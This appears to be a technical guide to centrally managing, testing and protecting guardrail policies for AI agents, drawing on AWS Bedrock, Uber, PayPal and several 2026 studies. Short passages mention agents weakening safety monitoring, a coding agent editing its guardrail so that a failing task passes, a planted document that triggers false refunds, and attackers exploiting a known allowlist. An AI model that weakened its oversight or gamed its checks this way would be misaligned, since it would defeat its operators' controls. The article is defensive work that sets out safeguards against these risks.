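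Since April 2026, AWS has been able to add the guardrail itself, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). A large customer typically divides its work among many AWS accounts, arranged in units under one management account. The security team creates a guardrail in the management account and publishes a numbered version of it, which nobody can alter afterwards. It then writes a policy that names this version. Shortened from the example in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, it looks like this:

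```json
{
  "bedrock": {
    "guardrail_inference": {
      "us-east-1": {
        "config_1": {
          "identifier": { "@@assign": "<guardrail>:1" },
          "model_enforcement": {
            "included_models": { "@@assign": ["ALL"] },
            "excluded_models": { "@@assign": ["<embedding model>"] }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The team attaches the policy to the whole organisation, to one unit or to a single account. Every account below that point inherits it, and AWS applies the guardrail to all their Bedrock model calls except those to excluded models. Developers don't have to add anything to their requests, but the accounts need permission to use the guardrail.

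The `:1` is the guardrail's version number. If the security team improves the guardrail, agents keep using version 1 until the team publishes version 2 and updates the policy to match. This prevents accidental changes but adds a step that someone can forget. The guardrail belongs to one AWS region, here `us-east-1`, so a company that works in three regions has to repeat the update in each. Until it finishes, the same agent may face different rules in Virginia and Frankfurt.

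The list of excluded models exists because one rule rarely suits every model. Embedding models, which a company might use to search its documents, don't support guardrails, so calls to them fail if a central policy requires a guardrail. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first.

An application can mark parts of its text for checking, and the central policy determines whether the guardrail checks only those parts or everything. The default is to check everything, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* calls the safer choice for a company that doesn't want to rely on its developers to mark the right text. The full version of the sample policy above sets the guardrail to check only the marked parts of system prompts, so it skips any system prompt without marks. That may be fine for a company that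 trusts its own prompts, but an administrator should know about this setting before copying the policy.

### Shared and separate lists at Uber

All of Uber's agents refer to the guardrail's shared blocklist of attacks, so a new entry reaches every agent at once. Pal and colleagues explain that each agent also has a separate allowlist, which its own team manages.

When a team publishes a policy, the system copies the agent's lists into a snapshot that later edits don't change. To change an allowlist already in use, the team clones it, edits the clone, and submits the edited clone for testing and review. A new snapshot doesn't require a new release of the servers that run the guardrail's model.

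This division makes sense. Attacks on a ride-booking agent and a payments agent look much alike, so both benefit from the same entry. But an edit to a list by the payments team shouldn't change the ride-booking agent's purpose.

Mistakes in the shared list spread just as quickly, however. If the retailer added "asks for another person's order details" to a shared blocklist, the entry would stop customers from getting each other's order details through the chat agent, but it would also stop the internal staff assistant from looking up customers' orders, which is most of its job. A shared blocklist should therefore block only things that no agent should ever do.

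### Adding a rule after deployment

In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new central rule takes effect without any change to the agents. Their system turns every proposed action into a record with standard fields, whether the action is a tap on a phone's screen, a tool call or the use of a program's interface. One enforcement point checks the records against a central store of rules, so a company can write a rule once for agents built in different ways.

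Like FORGE, the enforcement point keeps a history of all the agents in a session, so a central rule can stop a sales agent from emailing a customer a report containing payroll data that another agent read.

For the test of new rules, the team prepared 30 actions that the system's existing rules allowed. It then added rules such as one that forbids copying a phone number from the contacts app into a calendar event:

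| Type of case | Cases | Correct after the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Action clearly matches the rule | 6 | 6 |
| Action differs from the rule, for example in its target | 12 | 11 |
| Borderline match | 12 | 10 |

The new rules reached the enforcement point in all 30 cases. The three failures came from how the system compared values. It could match a short number, or the last few digits of a phone number, to the full phone number in its records. It also treated email addresses as different when they differed only in capitalization.

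These are ordinary programming errors and easy to fix, but they matter more in a central system because every agent uses the same comparison. If the retailer's system treated a four-digit order number as part of someone's phone number, all its agents could start having trouble with that order at once.

The experiment used only thirty constructed cases, and it tested whether a rule works once installed, not how fast it reaches dozens of separate enforcement points. Chen and colleagues have better evidence that one set of rules can cover varied actions. They applied a fixed policy to 1,220 proposed tool calls from AgentDojo runs. Simple checks and a small model assessed the actions first, and a larger model handled the 41% that needed a final review. The system judged 97.6% of the actions correctly and interfered with 2.0% of the safe ones, compared with 91.5% and 11.4% when the larger model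 alone judged every action.

The system blocked 82.5% of attacks on a live Android emulator, compared with 95.3% in a controlled set of 300 cases. It can't check anything an agent does outside the connections the company has instrumented.

### When central and local rules conflict

PayPal's gateway handles most conflicts over access by letting each layer of rules narrow, but never widen, what the layers above it permit. A model must first be in the company's catalogue. Central administrators can then restrict it to certain leaders' organisations or business units. A unit's administrator can switch the model off for that unit, but can't switch on a model that the central team has locked. Cedar gives a central team similar protection, because a `forbid` overrides any `permit` another team writes.

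There is one exception for access. During a pilot (a trial with a fixed end date), the pilot's own lists can determine which models its participants may use.

Spending follows a different rule, which lets a business unit's cap exceed the company-wide one. Suppose the company-wide cap is $500 a month and the central team has set a locked maximum of $800. If a unit gets approval for $700, its people may spend $700. The gateway rejects a request for $900. If the central team later lowers the maximum to $600, the unit's cap also drops to $600. The central team can also lock the cap at exactly $500 so that no unit can change it. This flexibility seems reasonable for budgets because overspending only loses money, whereas leaked customer data can't be taken back.

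On Bedrock, local teams can add protections but not remove them. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), which describes the preview version, a model call may be subject to an organisation's guardrail, an account's guardrail and one named in the request. All three run, and if they set the same control differently, the most restrictive setting applies. AWS's announcement of the released version confirms that it enforces the union of the guardrails.

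However, the strictest setting wins only among the guardrails that run. Before any run, AWS merges the policies attached to the organisation, its units and the account into one effective policy. The author of a higher policy can specify which parts a lower one may override. If the higher policy allows it, a policy attached to one unit could therefore replace the organisation's guardrail with a weaker one. A development team can't do this by itself, because only the management account or an administrator it has authorised can manage these policies. AWS advises administrators to check the effective policy for a few representative accounts after every change.

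In Microsoft Foundry, unlike in Bedrock, an agent's guardrail replaces the one on its model, so a team can weaken a central rule unintentionally. Suppose the retailer's security team gives a model a guardrail that blocks personal information in replies and blocks violent content of medium severity or above. Another team uses the model for an agent that takes reports of injuries from faulty appliances. The guardrail keeps blocking customers' descriptions of their burns and cuts, so the team gives its agent a new guardrail that blocks only violence of high severity. The team forgets to include the check for personal information, so the agent's replies are no longer screened for it.

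| | Violent content blocked | Personal information in replies |
|---|---|---|
| Central guardrail only | Medium and high | Blocked |
| Team's guardrail replaces it | High only | Not checked |
| Both guardrails run | Medium and high | Blocked |

If the agent's guardrail replaces the model's, customers with burns can report what happened, but the agent may reveal other people's personal information. The security team could easily miss this, because its guardrail is still attached to the model and works for every agent without its own. If both guardrails ran, as on Bedrock, the personal information would stay protected, but customers with burns would still be blocked.

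The retailer wants the looser violence setting together with the check for personal information. In Foundry, the development team can do this by copying every control from the central guardrail and changing only the violence setting. But a copy doesn't receive later updates, so the security team would have to track down each copy whenever it changed the original. On Bedrock, the security team could attach a separate policy to the development team's account, provided the policies above it allow the override. This takes longer because the development team has to ask, but the security team knows about the exception.

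Running every guardrail and applying the strictest setting is the better default for rules that nobody may drop, such as those protecting customers' data. This works best when the central guardrail contains few controls, because each one has to suit every agent and local teams can't correct mistakes in it.

### Coding agents on employees' machines

Coding agents are harder to reach because much of their work happens on an employee's laptop. PayPal's gateway covers the part that leaves the machine by checking each model request sent through it against its current policies. A new rule therefore applies from the next request, even mid-session. The gateway's responses also report how much of a limit the developer has used, which coding agents can display as a live status line. Developers can't avoid these rules by going offline, because they would also lose access to the models behind the gateway.

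Some permissions can outlast a policy change. PayPal's internal platforms, including software that runs agents, can obtain a signed token that identifies the user and may contain a budget for a whole workflow. The gateway verifies the token without contacting the service that issued it, so if someone lowers the budget, the new amount presumably applies only to tokens issued afterwards. Each token expires, which limits how long the old budget can last.

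A model gateway has no control over a command that deletes files on an employee's laptop, so the company needs rules in the coding agent itself. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, accepts managed settings from an organisation, which override the employee's own. When settings are stored on the laptop, the agent works from a local copy that may be out of date. A laptop that has been offline for a week won't have received that week's changes, and a session that began before an update may continue under the old rules if the software reads its settings only at startup.

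Before a company relies on central policy updates, an administrator can test them by forbidding a harmless command while a session is open, then checking whether the agent can still run it in that session, after a restart, and on a laptop that was offline when the rule changed. If a rule has to take effect within minutes, enforcing it at the gateway or revoking the credential the agent needs for the action is safer.

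## How is a policy change tested before it blocks anything?

A mistake in a central policy edit reaches every agent. A typo in the retailer's refund limit could stop forty agents from paying refunds within a minute. Companies therefore run a new policy in shadow mode before enforcing it. The guardrail evaluates the new policy on real traffic and records its verdicts, but only the old policy can block anything. Shadow mode usually comes late, after simpler tests have caught the obvious mistakes.

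### Uber's release process

Suppose the retailer ran its chat agent behind Uber's Persona Guardrail, and the agent kept refusing questions about manufacturers' warranties because they weren't on its allowlist. In the process Pal and colleagues describe, a developer adds the missing intent to a copy of the list. A program can also draft such edits by grouping the guardrail's past mistakes, but it can't relabel examples, approve its own draft or change the live policy.

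The team then runs the copy on three sets of examples. The golden set holds clear cases that any version of the policy should get right, such as an ordinary refund request. The adversarial set holds attacks and difficult borderline cases. The production set is a sample of live traffic, which includes requests nobody would have thought to write down. The copy must meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on all three sets.

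A single accuracy score would be a poor substitute for these thresholds. In one of Uber's benchmark tests, a revised allowlist was more accurate overall and cut false allows from 5.1% to 2.7%, but false blocks rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. That rise is only about four messages, and Uber scored the two versions on different thirds of the benchmark, so it may be due to chance.

Uber tests an edit on different examples from the ones that prompted it. If ten complaints about warranties led to a new entry, passing those ten would show little about how it handles others. Uber keeps near-duplicates, messages from the same conversation and variants of the same attack campaign together, either in the development set or in the test set. Otherwise, the test would contain reworded copies of examples the developer had already seen. Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source.

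Old test cases are worth rerunning even when a change only loosens a policy, because widening a rule can block something it used to permit. *Agenra* (2026), which introduces a language for rules that depend on an agent's earlier steps, gives an example with 21 possible sequences of up to two steps. Widening a rule raised the number of permitted sequences from 11 to 15 but blocked one of the original 11. A saved test case for that sequence would catch the error.

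If the copy passes, an independent reviewer has to approve it before it goes live. It first runs in shadow mode on a sample of production traffic, then blocks messages in a limited rollout, and then becomes the active policy. The same fixed snapshot goes through every stage, so nobody can edit it after the tests. If something goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

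### Why disagreement isn't an error rate

Shadow mode produces two verdicts on each message, one from the old policy and one from the new. Either policy may be wrong when the verdicts differ, and both may be wrong even when they agree. Pal and colleagues use disagreements only to find examples worth investigating.

Measuring a guardrail's error rate requires labels from a source other than the guardrail. Uber has a stronger model judge the message against the agent's permitted purpose, without showing it the guardrail's verdict, which might sway it. Independent adjudicators then decide the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

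The retailer could compare two policies in the same way. Suppose that 10,000 messages pass through shadow mode, and that reviewers label every disagreement and a sample of the agreements. All the counts here are invented:

| Old policy | New policy | Messages | Labelled | Labelled "should be blocked" | Estimate for the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows | Blocks | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
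| Blocks | Allows | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocks | Blocks | 160 | 80 | 72 | 144 |
| Allows | Allows | 9,700 | 970 | 7 | 70 |

The policies disagree on 140 messages, or 1.4%, but this is not the error rate of either policy. By these estimates, 284 messages should be blocked. The old policy lets through 130 of them (46%), and the new one lets through 80 (28%). Of the 9,716 legitimate messages, the old policy blocks 46 (0.47%) and the new one blocks 56 (0.58%). The new policy therefore stops 50 more forbidden messages but also blocks 10 more legitimate ones, which is probably a good tradeoff for an agent that handles refunds.

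Of the new policy's 80 misses, 70 are in the last row, which covers messages that both policies allowed. A team that studied only the disagreements would never find them. The estimate of 70 is based on just seven messages, so the true number could easily be 30 or 140. The retailer should label more messages from that row before it relies on the 28%.

### Dry runs, approvals and pilots at PayPal

Some rules can be tested without waiting for new traffic. The spending caps on PayPal's model gateway apply to spending over the whole month, so an administrator can check a draft cap against current totals and see who already exceeds it. Sasidharan and colleagues also describe a "what-if" query that previews a change to model access without changing the live system.

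When a business unit's administrator at PayPal changes a spending cap, the change normally waits in a queue until a platform administrator approves it, though PayPal can allow automatic approval in some cases. Nobody may approve their own change, and a rejection must include a comment. PayPal can also tie an approval to the exact differences the reviewer saw. Otherwise, someone could submit a cap of $700 and change it to $7,000 after the reviewer has opened it but before they approve it.

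For larger changes, PayPal runs date-limited pilots with a few groups of users. Each pilot can be set to off, shadow or authoritative, and its rules take effect only in authoritative mode. Some pilots use a series of rising caps. An exception moves a person up to the next cap instead of removing the limit, so a forgotten exception does less damage.

### Replacing the policy engine

PayPal was similarly cautious when it replaced the engine that evaluates its rules, which was written in Go, with Open Policy Agent. It ran both engines side by side while a test suite checked that they made identical decisions in every enforcement mode. Engineers call this parity testing. It suits a change of engine because the decisions should stay the same, so any disagreement points to a fault.

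Agreement between the two engines doesn't prove that the policy is correct, because both could apply the same faulty rule. If both ran AWS's sample rule that wrongly excludes refunds of exactly $500, both would refuse those refunds and the test would pass.

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, measured how much this kind of test misses. Shaw's own governance system, Oathpost, evaluates each request with two engines and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. Shaw made 350 small changes to the engines' code, one at a time, and 343 of the altered versions loaded. For 66% of those, the engines disagreed on at least one test case. Another 25% passed every test, though some of those changes had no effect on behaviour. Five faults were in code that both engines share, so the engines agreed on the wrong answer, and only an expected result written by a person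 revealed the mistake.

Comparing verdicts alone isn't enough either. In another experiment, Shaw made the enforcement points drop a tool call's arguments before requesting a decision. The verdict stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only a comparison of the recorded requests exposed the fault. For example, if the retailer's gateway dropped the "reason" field from refund requests, comparing verdicts wouldn't reveal the loss until someone wrote a rule that used that field.

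Shaw also generated 1,360 cases with unusual values. These exposed a defect that the handwritten cases had missed, in which one enforcement point sometimes failed to consult the policy engine. The results come from one system on one laptop, but they are a good reason to mix generated cases with written expectations in a test set.

### Enforcing and non-enforcing modes on AWS

AWS's tool policies have separate `LOG_ONLY` settings for the whole policy engine attached to a gateway and for a single policy. According to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, an engine in this mode records whether it would allow or deny each call but doesn't enforce the decision.

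| Engine's mode | Policy's mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `ENFORCE` | `ACTIVE` | The policy can block calls |
| `ENFORCE` | `LOG_ONLY` | The gateway logs this policy's verdicts and enforces the active policies |
| `LOG_ONLY` | Either | The gateway logs everything and blocks nothing |

The engine's switch suits a gateway that has never enforced a policy. The policy's switch suits a new rule on a gateway already in use, because putting the whole engine into `LOG_ONLY` to try out one rule would also turn off the refund limit. New policies also need care because they are `ACTIVE` by default and take effect within seconds.

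For each policy being tested, AWS counts how often it matched a request and how often it would have changed the decision, which AWS calls a decision flip. If the number of flips stays at zero, AWS treats that as a sign that activating the policy won't block current traffic. That is reasonable for a new `forbid`, provided the trial covers a typical period. A trial in October, for example, won't include January's rush of returned presents. The flip count can also be misleadingly zero if the engine couldn't finish some evaluations, which AWS counts in a separate metric.

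A flip count can mislead when a change involves more than one rule. Suppose the retailer wants to lower its refund limit from $500 to $300. It adds a `permit` for refunds under $300 in `LOG_ONLY` and leaves the old `permit` in force. The count stays at zero because the old rule already allows every refund that the new one would. When the retailer deletes the old rule, all refunds from $300 up to $500 are blocked. If the retailer had instead tested a `forbid` on refunds of $300 or more, each of those refunds would have counted as a flip.

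AWS also tests each trial policy against the active policies but not against other trial policies. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a rule that looks reasonable alone can block most useful work when combined with others, so activating trial policies one at a time is safer.

For rules that use a classifier's score, AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks, then comparing them with labelled examples to choose a threshold. A team without labels can label a sample of cases with high, middling and low scores. As at Uber, the logs show how much a threshold would block, but the team needs labels to tell how much of that should be blocked.

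A quick trial with ordinary requests is still worthwhile after these steps. Jinno wrote one guardrail rule to cover two model services. AWS accepted it and marked it active, but the gateway then refused every ordinary request to one of them. Writing a separate rule for each service solved the problem.

### What shadow mode can't show

Shadow mode catches problems that earlier tests miss. In an experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the regressions, and shadow deployment found the other 40%, including some that appeared only under live timing. The experiment tested upgrades to the AI components of embodied agents, so the share may be quite different for guardrail policies.

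However, shadow mode blocks nothing, so it doesn't show how agents would respond to a refusal. If a new policy would have refused 30 refunds, the log records those 30 decisions, but not whether the agents would have asked a supervisor, repeated the call or told the customer something false. The log entries after each of those decisions are also unreliable because, as in Ray's example, a real block could have changed what happened next.

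Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested how far such a log can go. They recorded 7,200 runs of an agent in a sandbox where nothing was blocked, then considered two gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. They would approve a gate only if it kept harmful runs to 25% or less and the agent still completed enough tasks. The log alone couldn't settle either case:

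| | Harmful runs, from the log alone | After targeted reruns | With the gate live |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gate | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second gate | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

For the reruns, Zhao and colleagues restored the sandbox to its saved state just before a gate's first refusal and let the agent continue. They rejected the first gate and approved the second, the same decisions they reached from the live tests. The reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to support a decision. The retailer could do the same with a copy of its order system and simulated customers, since it can't return a real customer to an earlier state.

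Telling the agent about a gate also made it give up on more runs than predicted from the log. If the retailer adds a new refund limit to the system prompt on the day it starts enforcing the limit, its shadow results will have come from a slightly different agent, one that hadn't been told about the limit.

Limited enforcement is therefore the first test with real refusals. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that any such trial have a stop condition set in advance and someone with the authority to stop it. The paper also warns that restoring the old configuration doesn't undo what happened outside the system. If an agent pays out $20,000 in bad refunds under a loosened policy, restoring the strict one won't recover the money. For agents that change records, the paper therefore suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be more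 appropriate than a live trial.

A company can also limit a trial by type of action instead of by share of traffic. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes enforcing rules first on actions the company understands well and sending ambiguous ones to human reviewers. It also proposes measuring the reviewers' workload, because an overloaded team may bypass the gate.

### Urgent rules during an attack

A careful release can take weeks, and an attack can continue during that time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planted document is causing the retailer's agents to pay 20 false refunds of $450 a day. A proposed rule would catch all of them, along with 30 legitimate refunds a day. Testing the rule in shadow mode for a week would let through $63,000 in false refunds. Enforcing it immediately would prevent that loss but block 210 legitimate refunds over the same week.

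The retailer can avoid most of both problems by sending the suspicious refunds to supervisors instead of denying them. Honest customers wait a little longer, and supervisors get 50 extra cases a day. This works only if the supervisors have time to review each case.

Uber's shared blocklist suits urgent rules, but an entry written in a hurry gets the least testing and applies most widely. The slow part of a release is mostly waiting, so an emergency rule should skip the long trial but still go through the golden set, a second reader and a replay of yesterday's traffic. The first two might take half an hour, and the replay would show roughly how many customers the rule would affect. The rule should also be narrow, for instance covering one tool and one kind of refund, to limit the damage from a mistake.

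It makes sense to let restrictions take effect faster than relaxations. At PayPal, for example, a business unit's administrator can switch off a model for that unit without approval.

Emergency rules also tend to stay in place after the emergency ends, because people forget what they were for and don't want to be responsible for removing them. The retailer can give each rule a review date and put any permanent version through the normal process. On AWS, it can also move the emergency rule back to `LOG_ONLY` once the attack stops and see whether the rule still matches anything.

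## What happens when the central layer fails, and who may change it?

Testing can keep a bad rule out of a gateway, but the gateway can still break. If it stops responding, the retailer's forty agents can't check refunds against the limit, so someone must have decided beforehand whether those refunds go ahead. When a system can't complete a check, it fails closed if it refuses the action and fails open if it permits it.

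### What PayPal's gateway does when a part breaks

Sasidharan and colleagues list how PayPal's model gateway responds to each kind of failure. In simplified form:

| What fails | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that decides on each request | Rejects the request |
| Evaluation of an access rule | Denies access |
| Evaluation of a spending rule | Denies the request, or only logs the error in shadow mode |
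| The check for sensitive data | Doesn't send the prompt |
| Loading of a new policy bundle | Keeps the last good one |
| Validation of the configuration at startup | Refuses to start |
| The measurement service | Carries on as normal |

Access and data checks fail closed because a rule that lapses during every outage gives little protection. A card number could leave the company because the detector was down, or an attacker could cause the lapse deliberately by flooding the check with requests. If the check fails closed, the same flood causes an outage, which is bad, but people notice it.

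Measurement fails open because a gap in the statistics does less harm than cutting off 12,000 developers. The exception is a measurement that a rule depends on. Suppose the retailer caps each customer's daily refunds and the counter that adds them up crashes. The total stops rising, so the cap never blocks anything. The counter therefore has to fail closed, even though it looks like ordinary record-keeping.

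PayPal found that its usage records could also disappear unnoticed. An early version kept them in a queue in memory and lost some when the queue filled up, a server shut down, or a user disconnected early. The proxy now writes them to its access log, even when the service that makes the decisions is down.

When an update fails, a running gateway still has its previous working policy, which is usually safe to keep unless the update contained an urgent ban. That ban won't take effect until someone fixes the update. A gateway that is just starting has no earlier policy, so it refuses to serve. Restarting, the usual first response to a fault, is therefore risky, because a restarted replica that receives the same broken bundle will presumably stay down.

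The retailer can decide separately for each check what to do when it fails. A refund can wait in a queue until the limit check is working again. An answer about opening hours could go out without the topic classifier, since the worst likely result is an off-topic reply. Companies that rely on an outside classifier have faced this choice. OpenAI's Moderation API, which screens text for harmful content, returned errors or timed out for 1.3 hours on 23 April 2026, according to IsDown's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026).

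A check can also become slow without failing. DigitalOcean's *Guardrails Service Disruption Impacting Customers* (2025) describes a fault in December 2025 that could cause long response times for agents with guardrails attached. The harness therefore needs a time limit, after which it treats a missing verdict as a failure.

### Overhead and availability

In Sasidharan and colleagues' benchmark, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The test used a simulated model that always answered after 110 milliseconds. Doubling the load to about 2,300 requests a second made almost no difference, and no request failed. At the median delay, a refund that needs three model calls would take roughly 12 milliseconds longer, too little for a customer to notice.

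The benchmark covers only the core path, in which the gateway identifies the caller, finds the model, obtains a credential and rewrites the request. Timing stops when the upstream begins to answer, so the results exclude any work on the reply. All the simulated users shared one credential, which the gateway had already cached, whereas real users each have their own. The team didn't test higher loads and makes no claim about them.

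Content checks can take much longer than the core path. Uber's guard model alone typically takes about five times as long. When Cloudflare's AI gateway scans a streamed reply for sensitive data, it holds the reply back until it has the whole text, according to Cloudflare's documentation.

PayPal reports 99.999% "availability to business" for the gateway as of September 2026, which would allow about five minutes of downtime over a full year. PayPal presents this as a historical figure, not a commitment. Availability also doesn't measure whether the guardrails work, since a gateway that answers every request but has stopped scanning prompts could still look fully available.

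In routine maintenance, PayPal has replaced the gateway's software more than ten times while voice calls were live, without dropping any. During each replacement, the old copy stops accepting new calls and has up to an hour to finish its existing ones.

### Outages at AI gateways

A fault in a shared layer reaches every agent behind it at once. The best-documented public example comes from OpenRouter (2026), which offers many companies' models through one gateway. On 17 February 2026, an outside caching service it used to look up customers' keys dropped its connections, and about 20% of requests failed. The cache then came back empty, so every request needed a database lookup. The database couldn't keep up, and the failure rate rose to 80–90%. The outage lasted 38 minutes.

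OpenRouter's engineers first blamed a denial-of-service attack that was growing at the same time. They found the real cause two days later, when the cache failed again with no attack under way and caused another 35 minutes of errors.

During both outages, the gateway returned "User not found" to many customers, and some of them spent time checking valid keys. OpenRouter now returns a "service unavailable" error instead. Guardrails also need to distinguish a denial from an outage. An agent that receives "denied" when the policy engine is down may tell a customer that a refund is against company policy. If the agent instead learns that the check is unavailable, it can offer to try again later.

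No guardrail rule caused OpenRouter's outages. Public accounts of guardrail faults are mostly a sentence or two long. Two of these accounts concern Cloudflare's AI gateway. Pingoru's *Incorrect rejection of 400 errors for AI Gateway* (2026) reports that a validation change may have wrongly rejected some requests for about ten hours on 1 May. Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) reports that the gateway failed to scan certain prompts correctly for sensitive data for 21 minutes on 26 May.

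The second kind of fault is harder to notice, because users don't complain when their requests go through. The retailer can check for it every minute or so by sending a harmless message that the policy forbids and raising an alarm if the message gets through.

### One wrong identifier

A central administrator can cause an outage by mistyping a guardrail identifier. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect or malformed identifier makes all Bedrock calls fail across the target organisation. AWS repeats the warning in its launch announcement and adds that the safeguards won't be enforced either. Even so, the system fails closed, because the failed calls return no model output.

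Even with a correct identifier, enforcing a guardrail across an organisation causes runtime failures if it includes AWS's automated reasoning checks, which organisation-wide enforcement doesn't support. Each account's model calls also count towards that account's own guardrail quota, so a central team could push a busy account over its limit by enforcing a guardrail centrally.

AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* strongly recommends that, before enforcement begins, customers test whether every identity that will use the guardrail can call it from its own account. AWS also advises customers to monitor their activity logs for alerts about invalid policies, which help them find a mistake quickly, but only after calls have started to fail.

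Something similar may have happened on Microsoft's Azure. In a forum post titled *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, Khazraie Zamanpour (2026) reported that all models had suddenly begun rejecting requests with that error. A Microsoft moderator later recommended replacing the content filters as a workaround. The post doesn't establish whether the customer or Microsoft had changed something.

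### A comparison from ordinary infrastructure

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows how one bad file can disable a whole network, though it involved no AI agents. According to Cloudflare (2025), its machines read a file listing the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a bot. Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and sends it to its entire network, because attackers change tactics quickly.

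That day, a change to database permissions made the query behind the file return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the new one exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy crashed. Visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers' rules against bots would have blocked many real people.

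At first, only some of the files were bad, because engineers were updating the database in stages. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which made the team suspect an attack. Most customers also couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare service that was down.

Nobody had edited a rule about bots, so an approval process for policy changes wouldn't have caught the mistake. A gateway that kept its last good file, as PayPal's does, probably would have continued working. Cloudflare's engineers instead had to insert an earlier file by hand and restart the proxy. Cloudflare has since promised to treat its own generated files as cautiously as files from customers, and to add more global switches for turning features off.

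Keeping the last good policy file helps only if the new one fails to load. If someone mistakenly sets a refund limit of $50 instead of $500, the policy is still valid and every gateway would accept it. The retailer also needs a way to restore an old policy without going through the gateway, or its administrators may be unable to log in to undo a bad one.

### The control plane as a target

An attacker who manipulates one refund agent can misuse only that agent's permissions, but with control of a policy administrator's account they can raise the refund limit for all forty agents. The checks, still working as designed, will then approve refunds up to the new limit.

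SecurityWeek summarises guidance on this risk from NIST, the US standards agency. The guidance concerns zero trust, a security design in which a policy engine decides whether to grant each access request. An attacker with the right credentials could subvert the engine, and a legitimate user could do so by mistake. NIST therefore wants any configuration change to be "logged and subject to audit".

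The gateway also attracts attackers because it holds credentials. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that PayPal's gateway is a high-value target because it obtains credentials for every model provider. Respan, an AI platform that stored customers' keys for such providers, disclosed that about 4.5% of its users had keys compromised and that some of those users saw unexpected usage. The retailer takes on this risk if it keeps the payment system's key in its gateway. One copy of the key is still easier to guard than forty, and a key that expires quickly or works for only one application limits the damage if it is stolen.

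#### Who may change a policy

PayPal gives its administrators one of two roles. Platform administrators can act across the company, while business-unit administrators can act only within their assigned units. Someone who steals a business-unit administrator's account therefore can't change the rules for other units.

PayPal's approval queue handles spending caps that business units propose. Company-wide changes can do more damage, so they need a second person involved even more. The retailer could have the finance department set the refund limit and the security team publish it, with neither able to do both.

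#### Versions, signatures and logs

Version numbers let people restore an earlier policy and also help when two people edit at once. PayPal's system rejects any update to its model catalogue that is based on an outdated version, so nobody silently overwrites a colleague's work.

To protect policies on their way to the gateways, the publishing system digitally signs each policy bundle with a secret key, and gateways reject any bundle whose signature doesn't match. Someone who breaks into the server that stores the bundles therefore can't alter one without detection. An old, looser policy still carries a valid signature, so gateways should also reject bundles older than the one they have, unless an administrator has authorised a rollback. Signing doesn't help against someone who can log in as an administrator, since the system will sign whatever that person publishes.

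Logs help investigators find such a person afterwards. PayPal saves each policy change and its log entry in a single database transaction, so if the entry can't be written, the change doesn't happen. The log is append-only, so the software can add entries but not edit them. A person with full control of the database might still be able to edit them, so the retailer should send a copy of the log to a separate system that policy administrators can't alter.

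#### Keeping agents out

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Even without hostile intentions, a coding agent trying to get a failing task to pass may change the guardrail as part of the fix if it can edit it.

No agent should have credentials to publish or approve a policy, or to turn off logging. An agent can draft a policy, as long as a person reviews and publishes it. The easiest mistake is to let an administrator run a coding agent on a laptop logged in to the control plane, which gives the agent the administrator's access. Administrators can avoid this by using a separate account for policy work, on a machine without agents.

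Agents can also change what a policy does without editing its text. PayPal's rules depend on model tags and the staff directory, and FORGE's depend on sensitivity labels. An agent that can edit those records can change the verdicts, so the records need the same protection as the rules.

Permission to read the policies also needs some care, because attackers did best against Uber's guardrail when they knew its exact list of allowed intents. PayPal's gateway returns the same "not found" error for a model that doesn't exist and for one the caller isn't allowed to use, so callers can't use the error to discover hidden models. The retailer's refund agent needs to know why a refund was refused, but it doesn't need the whole policy file.

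### Central or distributed enforcement

If the retailer's shared gateway works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about nine hours a year, and all forty agents stop together. If each agent had its own equally reliable proxy, the total downtime would still be about 350 agent-hours a year, but the failures would come at different times. When the chat agent was down, customers could still use the telephone agent.

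This is an advantage of distributed enforcement, but a smaller one than it first appears. A specialist team can probably keep one gateway running more reliably than forty teams can keep forty proxies running. The gateway can also run as several replicas, so losing one machine doesn't stop everything.

Distributing enforcement gives little protection against a bad policy. Cloudflare's enforcement was spread over machines around the world, and they failed together because they all received the same file. Sending the file to a few machines first would have helped, and a company can do that whether its enforcement is central or distributed.

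The central design is more secure as long as the company protects the control plane well, because there are fewer places to guard and the agent cannot reach the check. With forty separate copies, an attacker who alters one affects only one agent, but the security team has to monitor all forty for changes.

The retailer would probably do best to write and approve policies centrally but divide enforcement by risk. Agents that move money could use one group of gateways and agents that only answer questions could use another, so that a fault in the second group wouldn't stop refunds. The payment system should also have its own refund limit, which the gateways' administrators can't change. Then someone who stole an administrator's account could raise the agents' limit from $500 to $50,000, but the payment system would still reject any refund above its own limit.
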